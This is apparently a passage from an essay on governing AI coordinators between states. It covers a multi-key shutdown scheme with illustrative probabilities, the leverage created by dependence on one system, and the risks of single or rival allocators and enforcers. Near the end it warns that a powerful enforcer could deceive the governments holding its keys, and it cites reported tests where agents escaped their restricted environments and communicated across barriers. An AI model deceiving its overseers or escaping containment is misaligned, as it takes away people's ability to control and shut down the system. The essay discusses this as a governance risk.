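Someone who can stop a coordinator can threaten to stop it, so a single off switch gives its holder the same power an operator would have. The members could divide that power. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and stopping the system takes a certain number of keys. In the table, each government has a 10% chance of using its key without good reason when an occasion arises, and a 10% chance of refusing to use it when the system has become dangerous. The governments act independently, and the percentages are invented.

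| Keys needed to stop the system | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that a necessary stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five keys to stop the system keeps the risks of a wrongful stop and of a failure to stop both under 1%. If a wrongful stop would only delay a few trade talks but a failure to stop could be catastrophic, requiring only two would be better. A system that only gives advice hardly needs this arrangement, because states can ignore the advice. For a more powerful system, the five governments would have to be independent of one another, so they could not all be close allies. The switch would also have to control the machines themselves, because otherwise whoever runs the data centre could ignore a vote to stop.

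### What dependence is worth

Even with an honest host and a good off switch, dependence creates power. Suppose that a state gains *V* a year from agreements it makes through a coordinator, and would gain *A* from its best alternative. Whoever controls the coordinator can demand concessions worth up to

*V* − *A*

before the state does better by leaving. If *V* is $100 million and the state's own negotiators could get it $80 million, the limit is $20 million. Now suppose that the ministry stops hiring negotiators because the coordinator does their work so well. Ten years later *A* has fallen to $30 million and the limit has risen to $70 million, although nothing about the coordinator has changed.

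Governments are likely to lose the skill of negotiating without the system unless they work to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers and workers to invest less in a skill once AI seems about to take it over. A state could keep a small team that regularly negotiates without the system, much as pilots practise flying by hand, though in most years the team would look like a waste of money.

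A second coordinator has the same effect at lower cost. If it could get the state $95 million, the first one's controller could demand only $5 million before the state switched. The two would need different owners and preferably different governments.

Competition between coordinators is hard to sustain because a coordinator becomes more useful as more parties join it. Forty states make 780 pairs, and a single coordinator can help any of them reach an agreement. If the states split evenly between two coordinators that can't work together, each serves only 190 pairs, and the other 400 pairs have no coordinator in common. States would tend to move to the larger coordinator until only one was left. Competition therefore depends on states being able to use several coordinators at once, or on coordinators being able to exchange proposals.

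### One adviser, allocator or enforcer, or several?

Advisers can meet that condition fairly easily. States negotiating a fishing agreement can ask three brokers for a draft, compare the drafts, and take what they like from each. If one broker repeatedly favours a particular country, its drafts will visibly differ from the others. Extra brokers are affordable because the institutional service needs so few chips.

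Three brokers based on the same model would be little better than one, since they would share its mistakes and any secret loyalty. Long raises a similar worry about AI tutors. If a few models answer every student's questions about politics and economics, students lose the competing sources that used to shape their opinions. The brokers should therefore use models from different developers, ideally in different countries. Even those models may share some biases, because several developers have trained theirs on the output of the same closed systems.

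Competition works less well for an allocator. If scientists set a limit of 100,000 tonnes of tuna and two rival allocators each distribute all of it, fleets will catch 200,000 tonnes. Each resource therefore needs one final list of quotas. States could still let systems compete to be the allocator, say for five-year terms, and keep the rules and records public so that a successor could take over.

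Governments could also use separate allocators for fish, vaccines and radio frequencies. A single allocator would find useful exchanges that separate ones would miss, such as more vaccine doses for a country that gave up part of its catch. But a country that challenged its fishing quota would have to worry about its vaccines. I think keeping those disputes apart is worth losing some exchanges, especially as governments could still arrange some of them through a broker that they are free to ignore.

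Neither one enforcer nor several looks safe. Two enforcers under rival governments would each have to treat the other as a threat and prepare to defeat it, creating an arms race, which is one of the problems a coordinating AI is supposed to solve. A single enforcer avoids the race because it has no equal, but that makes it close to Bostrom's singleton. Anyone who captured it would control the surveillance and robots that everyone else had given up trying to match.

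Dividing the keys would help only if the enforcer couldn't get around the people who held them. An enforcer that could find laboratories using the best AI to hide might well be able to deceive five governments. OpenAI's tests offer a small warning, because its agents escaped their restricted environments and communicated across barriers meant to separate them, even though the people who built those barriers were looking for such behavior.

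A less ambitious system could count chips, inspect records and report violations, while governments decided how to respond. It would be weaker than Goertzel's nanny, and governments might ignore its reports for political reasons. But it wouldn't need robots or a frontier model. Several countries could run their own versions and compare results, and a laboratory could dispute a mistaken report before anyone shut it down.
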